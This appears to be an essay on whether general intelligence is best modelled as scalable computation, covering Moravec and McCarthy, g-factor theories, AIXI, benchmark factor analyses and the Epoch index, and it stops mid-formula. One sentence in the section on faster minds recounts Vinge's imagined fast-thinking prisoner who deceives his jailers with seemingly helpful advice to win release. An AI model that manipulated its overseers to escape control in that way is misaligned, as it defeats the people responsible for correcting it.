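# Is general intelligence a matter of computing power? The scaling account and its rivals

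## What the scaling account claims

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. According to the scaling account, it is best modeled as a quantity that grows with the amount of computation a system performs, given general methods that researchers already have. Other researchers and philosophers explain it mainly by how a mind searches through possibilities, how it represents problems, how efficiently it learns, the structure it starts with, or the body it acts through. The dispute covers human and animal minds as well as machines, but machines are especially useful for studying the question because researchers can increase the computation and see what happens.

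### The exchange of May 1976

Two researchers at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory set out the main positions fifty years ago. One of them, Hans Moravec, argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that AI was making poor progress because its computers were about a million times too weak.

He reached the million in two ways, the first of which was through vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, which Moravec treated as a picture of a million dots arriving ten times a second. He guessed that the visual cortex performs about a thousand simple operations on each picture, such as finding edges, which makes 10,000 whole-picture operations a second. The PDP-10, a typical machine in the big AI laboratories, needed about 160 seconds for one. By this estimate the brain was 1.6 million times faster, though Moravec divided this by ten because a program could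 skip the uninteresting parts of a picture.

Moravec also made the estimate by counting changes of state. He assumed that the nervous system has 40 billion neurons, each able to fire or stay silent every millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10 managed between 8.5 and 27 million, depending on how much of its work one discounts as redundant. The ratio is therefore about 1.5 to 5 million, so "a million" is a rounded and rather low figure. Moravec admitted that his assumptions were open to attack, particularly the assumption that neurons are simple switches. He also cited a comparison of species in which the cleverer animals have more neurons.

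Moravec thought the gap mattered because of its effect on research. He believed brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known but too slow to run, so researchers were wasting years looking for shortcuts that might not exist. He wrote that a shingle will fly with enough power, and compared these researchers to people designing the perfect aeroplane from first principles when they needed an engine.

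In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, John McCarthy (1976) replied that even a billion times the processing power of 1976 might not produce human-level intelligence with the ideas then available, and that the computers of the time might produce it if someone programmed them well enough. He granted that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase, but called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

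McCarthy also used Moravec's own figures to argue that anyone with a brute-force method for vision could have shown it working in 1976, very slowly, on a single photograph. If the cortex performs a thousand operations on each picture, and a PDP-10 takes 160 seconds per operation, then the machine can do everything the cortex does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model would need nine hours.

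This is a good argument against the claim that the methods were known, but it does not refute another part of Moravec's case. People discover methods by trying them out, and nobody tries very many when each picture takes two days. Computing power can therefore matter to the research even where the finished program did not lack it.

### Algorithms, compute and neural networks

An algorithm is an explicit step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as the method children learn at school for adding long columns of figures. Computation means carrying out such a procedure. Alan Turing defined the idea precisely in 1936, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* recounts. He described an idealised device that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols one at a time on an endless tape. He proved that one such device can imitate any other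 if it is given the other's table. An ordinary computer can do the same until its memory runs out.

Compute is the number of elementary arithmetic operations a system performs. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single addition, multiplication or similar operation on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means floating-point operations per second, a measure of speed rather than amount.

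Most leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, the strength of the connection the number came through, then adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Each connection therefore takes about two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition. In a network for images, the early layers may pick out edges and the deeper ones faces, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from a commission that advises the US Congress, defines parameters as the weights and other values that a network learns.

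The network's parameters are set during training rather than written in by hand. For each example, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Inference is the use of the trained network on new input. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine performing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many.

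The scaling account covers both training compute and inference compute, which correspond roughly to study and thinking time. Until about 2025, most improvement came from training larger models on more data with more compute. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a growing share has come from training models further after their initial training and from letting systems compute for longer before they answer.

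Neural networks also eventually solved the problem that Moravec and McCarthy were arguing about. In 2012 a network called AlexNet far outperformed every earlier program on a standard test of classifying photographs, and general-purpose systems now handle images routinely. This progress required both training methods that the vision programs of 1976 did not use and vastly more computing power than a PDP-10 could supply, so each man was about half right.

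Researchers use "effective compute" to mean physical compute multiplied by a factor for how much better algorithms have become at using it. If a new algorithm reaches the same score with a third of the operations, effective compute triples even if the hardware stays the same. The concept is useful for forecasting, but it can also make the scaling account impossible to refute, because any clever idea that works can be counted as more effective compute. A fair test has to separate physical compute from algorithmic improvement.

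### Whether a mind computes, and how much

The computational theory of mind is the view that the mind is a computing system. Its classical defenders hold that thinking is literally computation, whether in neurons or silicon. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) describes the view as a cluster of positions, some built on language-like symbols and others on networks of simple units. These positions share a claim about what kind of process a mind is. How intelligent a mind is, and whether that depends on how much it computes, is a separate question.

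Doing more computation doesn't by itself make a program more intelligent. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time, which takes 999,999 additions, while another uses the formula n(n+1)/2 and gets the same correct answer in three operations.

So one can consistently hold that minds compute and deny that intelligence depends on how much they compute. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, held that thinking is computation over sentences in an inner language. He argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John because both thoughts combine the same parts in the same way. This explanation depends on the form of the symbols, so a processor a thousand times faster would add nothing to it. Similarly, McCarthy expected in 1976 that the right program would produce human-level intelligence on the machines he already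 had.

Both sides can use Turing's result about imitation, but it does not settle the matter. If every general-purpose computer can in principle run the same programs, a supporter of Moravec will say that weak and strong machines differ only in speed and memory. A supporter of McCarthy will answer that the machines are then all alike and the program makes the difference. Some theorists of the embodied mind, as Colombo notes, reject the computational theory altogether, and for them the question of how much a mind computes does not arise.

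### The argument

The scaling account rests on three premises:

1. General intelligence comes in degrees that one number can order.
2. More processing gives more of it.
3. Known general methods of search and learning suffice to turn processing into it.

Therefore general intelligence is best modelled as scalable computation.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, summarized most of this in early 2025, when he wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". A logarithm rises by the same amount each time the quantity inside it grows tenfold. By Altman's formula, going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations adds as much intelligence as going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ did, but takes ten times as many additional operations. He counted data among the resources, so the claim is about more than compute. He gave no unit for intelligence, which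 makes the formula hard to check.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a study from Google DeepMind, offer something more careful. For the single number they borrow a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. They then consider an argument for scaling that starts from search. Learning is a search through possible models of the world and planning is a search through possible futures, so if search is at the heart of intelligence, more compute means more search and more intelligence. (Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which use more computing tend to win in the end, is their source for this.)

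They immediately raise McCarthy's objection. Simply giving brute-force search more compute fails in nearly every domain that isn't a toy, including chess, and the breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. As Moravec had already observed in his essay, the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of components. If each component comes in ten kinds, a computer a million times faster can exhaustively search designs with only six more components. Moravec thought that evolution and engineers get around this by building in stages, so that they only search over small additions to something that already works. But building in stages is a method, so the scaling account depends heavily on whether the methods now known are good enough.

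Two rival accounts amend the claim that more processing gives more intelligence. Those who put search first accept that processing matters, but argue that the gain from more of it depends on how many hopeless candidates the system can avoid examining. Those who favour representation argue that a good encoding can make a hard problem solvable with very little processing, as the two adding programs illustrate.

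For defenders of efficient learning, the single number should measure how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience. Skill gained by adding resources does not count. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell hold a related view, that doing "more with less" is integral to intelligence. Those who stress built-in structure deny that general methods suffice. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), for example, claims that structure is a condition for learning in brains, whereas the scaling account treats it as a by-product of scale. Defenders of embodiment deny that extra processing produces general intelligence in a system with no body to sense and act through.

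*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) also rejects the use of a single number to measure general intelligence. It argues that general intelligence depends on several properties, none of which reduces to the others, so progress on one is weak evidence of progress overall.

These disagreements are current and well funded. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who have left the leading AI companies to build something else, but it also reports little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that scaled-up language models will ever reach human level. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He accepts the value of compute but doubts that the known methods are enough, which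 is close to what McCarthy conceded in 1976.

### What would make it the best model

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. "Best modelled" is a comparison, and a rival could accept every premise and still offer a better model. Moravec was right that a shingle flies if the engine is strong enough, but horsepower explains little about why a wing lifts or an aeroplane stalls. Which model is best therefore depends on its purpose, and there are at least three purposes it could serve.

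A good model of intelligence should let people predict how capable a system will be. Genewein and colleagues point out that the scaling account has an advantage here. Of the four routes they consider from human-level AI to something far beyond it, scaling is the only one for which forecasters can fit a model to past data. They have no such data for inventions that have not happened yet. But forecasts based on past trends can still be wrong. In 1976 Moravec extrapolated the falling price of electronics and expected a million dollars to buy the equivalent of a human brain within ten years. By 1998 he expected human equivalence in the 2020s, although by then he had cheap machines in mind.

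A model should also explain why one system can do what another cannot, and what would have happened if things had been different. A correlation between computing power and success is weak evidence for such an explanation. The economist Robin Hanson made this point about Moravec's later work in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Moravec had cited chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition as fields where progress had kept pace with hardware. Hanson objected that many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they looked limited by processing speed, and had chosen fields that seemed limited by how much a program knew. If those researchers had judged correctly, Moravec's examples showed only that hardware matters where it is the bottleneck.

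For people trying to build AI, the scaling account raises the question of how to divide money between researchers and computers. Hanson asked whether Moravec would sack most AI researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a toy model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations, at a total of $200 million a year, reach human-level AI in year 20, when their machines become fast enough. Sacking seven-eighths of them and giving the rest eight times the computing power each moves the date up to year 17, and keeping only ten researchers moves it up to year 14. Moravec did not believe the last figure, because ten people could not do enough trial and error. Hanson replied that the model needed a term for how the rate of successful trials depends on both researchers and machines. He noted that without some penalty for having too many workers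 at once, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

An account can pass one of these tests and fail another. A harbour master can forecast high water from old tide tables without knowing that the moon affects the tides, but the tables won't help him build a tidal barrier somewhere new. Similarly, the scaling account could turn out to be the best guide to what AI systems will be able to do in two years but a poor explanation of why people are cleverer than chimpanzees. Its rivals could offer a convincing explanation of what intelligence consists of but no way to estimate when it could be built or how much it would cost.

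## Is general intelligence one quantity?

The first premise of the scaling account is that one number can rank minds by general intelligence. Psychologists have argued about a version of this claim since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians call this a positive correlation. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 means that they have no straight-line relation, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises.

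### The general factor in human test scores

Spearman explained the pattern by supposing that everyone has some amount of a general ability, which he called g, and that each test also needs a specific ability of its own. A test's loading is how strongly it depends on g. If the specific abilities are unrelated, two tests share only g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test with a loading of 0.7 would correlate at 0.56.

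In factor analysis, researchers work backwards from a table of correlations to the loadings that would produce it. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of their variance, the usual measure of spread, as possible. This sum, the first component, is called a general factor when all its weights are positive and it captures far more variance than any other component. In people it typically captures 40 to 60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

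The general factor is also fairly robust. As Krakauer recounts, general factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and people's scores on the factor predict their education, job performance and health. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. The psychologist Arthur Jensen identified it with processing speed or neural efficiency. If Jensen was right, people differ in general intelligence largely because some brains process information better than others, which would fit the scaling account very well. But the correlations alone do not favour Jensen's view over that of psychologists who deny that a general ability exists.

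### A general factor without a general ability

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate with no common power behind them. Suppose the mind has many small, independent processes, and each test draws on a sample of them. If two tests each add up six processes and share four, they correlate at 4/6, or about 0.67, because two-thirds of the variance in each score comes from processes that also feed the other. (This assumes that all the processes vary equally from person to person.)

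A slightly larger example produces a strong general factor even though no process contributes to every test. Eight independent processes are divided into four pairs, and each of four tests leaves out a different pair. Each test adds up six processes and any two tests share four, so every correlation is 4/6, or 0.67. The first component then captures (1 + 3 × 0.67)/4 of the variance, or 75%, which is more than psychologists usually find in people.

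Thomson's theory can also explain why different sets of tests agree closely. A large enough set will draw on most of the mind's processes, so two large sets will rank people in nearly the same order.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. On their view a child's abilities start out independent but help one another to grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes an arithmetic lesson easier to follow. In a simple version with two abilities, each one ends up at a limit of its own plus a fraction c of the other's final level:

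x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁

Even if the limits K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated across children and have equal variance, the final abilities correlate at 2c/(1 + c²), which is about 0.55 when c is 0.3.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Thomson's, but it gives more weight to the processes that matter in nearly every test, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind. Other processes matter only in verbal tests or only in spatial ones. The widely used processes act as bottlenecks, so someone who keeps losing track of the question can't make up for it with a good vocabulary.

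All of these theories accept g as a statistical regularity but deny that it is a single cause. They are compatible with the first premise, because one can still rank people by a number that has many causes. They raise a difficulty for the second premise, that more processing gives more intelligence. If Jensen is right, a faster brain should raise every score at once, but if Thomson is right, raising every score might require improving many unrelated processes. Better hardware could perhaps improve them all together, but then the processes would share a cause and would no longer be independent.

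### Intelligence as a single number by definition

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided these statistics in 2007 by defining intelligence as one number from the start. Written out in full, the Legg-Hutter score that Genewein and colleagues borrow is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action given everything observed so far. An environment μ is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to specify counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30. The agent's score Υ is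 the sum of these weighted rewards.

An ideal agent called AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives simpler environments higher probability. It updates these probabilities with each new observation by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. It then chooses the course of action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. This can mean exploring, when the information is likely to bring more reward than the agent loses by exploring. A specialist can still do better than AIXI in a particular environment, because the score is a weighted average over all environments.

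No computer can run AIXI. That would require working out what every possible program outputs, including programs that run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved that no general procedure can identify those programs. K(μ) is incomputable for the same reason, so nobody can calculate an exact Legg-Hutter score either.

One can approximate AIXI by considering only programs up to a certain length and running each for a limited time. The approximation improves with more compute, which gives the scaling account some theoretical support. But there are about 2ᴸ programs of length L, so each extra bit doubles the compute needed. Going from 20-bit to 30-bit hypotheses takes about a thousand times as much, and each environment this adds carries less weight than the ones already covered. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for linear gains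 in intelligence. They also argue that training a large network to predict internet text can be seen as a more practical approximation of AIXI, though they do not consider the argument conclusive.

The definition makes the first premise true, but only because a weighted average turns any list of scores into one number. Two agents with opposite strengths can have the same Υ. The weights also depend on the programming language used to find each environment's shortest program. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which theorists often treat as negligible, but 20 extra bits would cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Which of two real agents scores higher could therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of language. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may matter in practice, and that an average over all computable worlds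 may be the wrong measure for the world people live in.

### General factors in AI models

The premise is more interesting as the empirical claim that systems better at some things tend to be better at the rest. Researchers can test this on AI by repeating Spearman's analysis with models instead of people and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) instead of mental tests.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did so in 2024 with 591 language models and 12 benchmarks. As Krakauer reports, they found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled the knowledge that people acquire by study and they found little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. (François Chollet had already objected in 2019 that enough training data can buy a high score.)

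More recent models show much the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Only one factor in the scores was stronger than those random data would produce. It explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a lower figure. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with scores on at least eight of them, and uses estimates for missing scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second, barely distinguishable from noise, combined strength at agentic tasks (long jobs such as operating a computer) with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored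 highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

These figures aren't directly comparable with human ones because the models come from different years, and newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size would correlate with arithmetic scores because both increase with age. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warned that benchmarks covering models from many years will tend to show higher correlations.

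Krakauer tried to correct for the effect of release dates on the general factor. He analysed 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component captured 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model fell above or below the line. The first component still captured 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive. A model that is unusually good on one benchmark for its release date therefore tends to be unusually good on the others. Release dates inflate the general factor but do not create all of it.

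Krakauer's evidence for the "fall" in his title is much weaker. When he divided the models by date and used four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering had begun to appear. He interprets this decline as a sign that AI abilities are diversifying, but concedes that four models are too few to confirm it. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would typically capture roughly 64% of the variance as well.

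Krakauer also reports that seven of the ten correlations turn negative once he removes the general factor. Most of this follows from the arithmetic of removing it. Subtracting an almost equally weighted sum from five sets of scores leaves remainders that add up to about zero, so a model with a high remainder on one test must have low remainders on others. The average correlation therefore has to be around −0.25, and he found −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive, competition mathematics with graduate-level science and school arithmetic with programming, are more informative. They suggest at least two narrower groups of abilities under the general one.

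Model size could explain much of what release date doesn't, because models released in the same month can have very different numbers of parameters. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns considers this a defect, because a researcher trying to measure mathematical ability doesn't want to measure the number of parameters instead. If Kearns is right, the finding would support the scaling account, because larger models tend to do better across the board and developers can pay to build them. However, larger models usually get more training data as well, so the correlation doesn't show that size alone causes the improvement.

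Models could also improve across many tasks without having a single general ability, an explanation that resembles Thomson's. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" world, in which abilities are separate and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

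Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would make little sense if one general ability were enough for all of them, unless that training also improves the general ability. A new benchmark for an unusual skill would be a fairer test, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for it. If the contingent explanation is correct, adding compute will keep raising scores on all benchmarks only while developers keep supplying data for each new skill.

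### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the best-known attempt to give every AI model a single score, combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Building it is difficult because no benchmark stays useful for long. Early models score close to zero on the hard benchmarks and recent models get nearly everything right on the easy ones, so models from different years have few useful tests in common.

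Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by estimating the capability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. Their formula is:

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α, which differs between benchmarks, sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

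The data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. A computer adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can therefore appear on the same scale without sharing a benchmark, if other models' scores link the benchmarks they took.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Epoch AI later rescaled the published index so that GPT-5 scores 150.

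Ho and colleagues use a single number for simplicity, though they grant that no single number fully captures what a model can do. Their formula works quite well, explaining 71% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But Claude models did better than it predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

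The index orders models better than it measures the distance between them. Degrees of temperature are equal steps, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that points on the index are equal only by stipulation. The distances depend on the choice of a logistic curve, and other curves can fit the scores about as well. The formula also requires the curve to have the same basic shape for every benchmark, which is doubtful. In addition, people design benchmarks to separate the models of their day. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared in 2024, around the same time as reasoning models, which may have exaggerated how much progress sped up that year.

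Comparing the index with time horizons shows how much the choice of scale matters. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that each additional unit on their original scale multiplies the horizon by about 40, so steady progress on the index is exponential progress in time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability in equal steps, this update would be a bigger advance than everything in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes that, but there is no better reason to think the index's own units measure capability in equal steps.

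Altman's logarithmic formula has the same problem. One could relabel the intelligence scale so that intelligence grows in direct proportion to resources, without changing anything about the models. The first premise is unaffected because it only requires that systems can be ordered by intelligence. Claims about diminishing returns to compute need either a scale with meaningful distances or a particular outcome to measure, such as the cost of solving a given set of problems.

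### Comparing models with people

A single scale of intelligence works reasonably well for people, because they have similar brains, and for language models, because they have similar designs and training. It works badly for comparing people with models. Most people solve nearly all the abstract visual puzzles in a benchmark such as ARC-AGI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, skilled people from outside the field score 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best models score about 95%. Many models do well on the science questions but poorly on the puzzles, so no single index can rank people and models correctly on both tests.

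An extension of the Epoch index from the end of August 2026 gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. It includes nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. Each benchmark draws on the four abilities to different degrees, and strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. The results depend heavily on which ability one looks at:

| Ability | Best models at the end of August 2026 |
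|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human level |
| Agentic tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence") | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on them |

The four-ability version predicts scores that weren't used to fit it much better than a single index does. But the data don't firmly establish these particular four abilities. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the analysts added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, putting the average person ahead of the best models on abstract puzzles.

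Similar total scores can also hide different weaknesses. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten models and eleven people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer contain any. People mainly had trouble remembering what they had opened, and came close to a perfect score when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had this record, yet several scored near zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when it got a text description along with the picture, though the text contained no new information.

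Across the three tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse under the same conditions as people. For the other eight models, the relation between human and model performance was weak or negative. The human sample is tiny and stronger models have since replaced most of these, so the exact scores matter less than the mismatch between the conditions that were hard for people and those that were hard for most of the models.

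One mind can still be far more capable than another. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that warns against building superintelligence, agrees that intelligence is not one-dimensional but points out that people vastly outperform chimpanzees. If one mind is at least as good as another at every task under consideration, and better at some, it ranks higher however we weight the tasks. The weights matter only when each mind is better at something, as bats are better than people at sonar.

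### What one can infer from a general factor

A general factor is mainly useful for prediction. A new language model that does well on several benchmarks will probably do well on similar ones, and the Epoch index gives a reasonable estimate of its scores. This is almost all the first premise needs for forecasting, as long as the systems being compared are similar.

The same inference is much weaker across different kinds of mind. Someone who passes a difficult medical exam can probably learn an unfamiliar card game easily, because these abilities go together in people. A language model passing the exam, even with a higher mark, does not justify the same prediction, because the evidence that these abilities go together comes from people.

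Finding a general factor also does not show how to increase general intelligence. Most people can repeat about seven digits from memory, and some have trained themselves to repeat hundreds, but this does not make them exceptional at everything else. Similarly, a developer can train a model on material close to a benchmark and improve little besides its score on that benchmark. Extra compute may improve abilities more broadly, because every ability of a model depends on computation. Correlations between tests cannot establish whether it does. Researchers would have to change the amount of computation while keeping the rest of the system fixed, and see which abilities improve.

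## Would a faster, larger or copied mind be more intelligent?

The second premise of the scaling account is that more processing gives more general intelligence. Thought experiments can test this in a way that correlations cannot, because they keep a mind's program fixed and change only its speed, its memory or the number of copies. This helps to separate the effects of extra processing from those of a better program, even though nobody could build most of the minds described.

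In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, somewhat as people are cleverer than chimpanzees. Faster chips could turn a human-level mind into a speed superintelligence. It is harder for the scaling account to establish whether more processing would also produce a quality superintelligence.

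### A faster mind

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. He asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would produce any human insight, and clearly expected the answer to be no. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take about nine hours. Vinge called a human-level mind with a faster clock "weakly superhuman". He thought strong superhumanity would require more than speed, though he found it hard to say what.

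Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind refutes the idea that any program becomes intelligent if it runs fast enough. But the scaling account only makes this claim for general methods of search and learning, and a supporter can say that the dog doesn't have them. Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. Evolution rewired our ancestors' minds without a designer. A computer that simulated a whole population of dogs, with mutations and selection for solving problems, might therefore eventually reach human insight. This would use far more computation than running one dog's mind, and the computation would go towards finding better minds.

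Speed helps a mind much more if it already has general abilities. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, and so gets about 19,000 years of thinking time each week. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find advice to give them that seemed helpful but led to his release. Bostrom suggests that a copy of a human mind running 10,000 times faster could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis would presumably be no better than one the same person wrote over four or five years at normal speed.

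Daniel Dennett argued that speed is part of intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to act on it is not intelligent in practice, however complex its brain. His essay "Fast Thinking" (1987) was a reply to John Searle, who had imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language.

However, the speed a mind needs depends on its surroundings. If the traffic were also a million times slower, the same driver would stop in time. Dennett's argument therefore supports a minimum speed for each environment, but it does not show that doubling the speed of a mind already above that minimum makes it more intelligent. That depends on what the program does with the extra time. A chess program can examine more moves, while Vinge's dog would only have more of a dog's ordinary experiences. Faster thinking also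 can't speed up some kinds of work. Genewein and colleagues point out that it doesn't shorten experiments unless a computer can simulate them accurately, so a very fast chemist would spend most of her time waiting for results.

### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses from memory. Its programmers store every possible conversation, up to a certain length, in which the machine's replies make sense. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line. It would pass a Turing test of that length, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Block said it would have the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to its programmers. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a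 system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

The machine has a vast memory but does very little processing. If the programmers arrange the table like a dictionary, finding the reply to a conversation of 1,000 characters takes roughly 1,000 steps, one for each character. The machine can talk as well as a person with so little computation because somebody worked out all the answers beforehand. In the terms used for AI models, the table moves nearly all the computation from inference to training, so it is less of a problem for the second premise than it first seems.

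The lookup table would also need an impossible amount of space. With 100 possible characters, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, strings of 1,000 characters, which is about the length of a long paragraph. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if the table left out nonsense, and only ten characters could sensibly come next at each point, it would still have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. The full table would also be extremely slow. Even with one entry per atom, packed as tightly as in a solid, it would be over 10⁶⁴⁰ light years across, so a signal would take over 10⁶⁴⁰ years to cross it. Dennett could therefore deny that the table is intelligent without looking inside it.

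Block answered complaints about size by saying that his machine only had to be conceivable, because his claim was about the concept of intelligence, which should not depend on how many atoms exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), arguing that efficiency is what separates Block's table from a thinker. Each extra character in the conversation makes the table up to 100 times larger, whereas a person can talk for another hour with the same brain. Aaronson also observed that a suitable table exists in theory for conversations of any fixed length, so nobody can prove that computers are incapable of human conversation without taking into account the resources they may use.

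Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns a similar idea into a formula:

intelligence density = log₂ N / C

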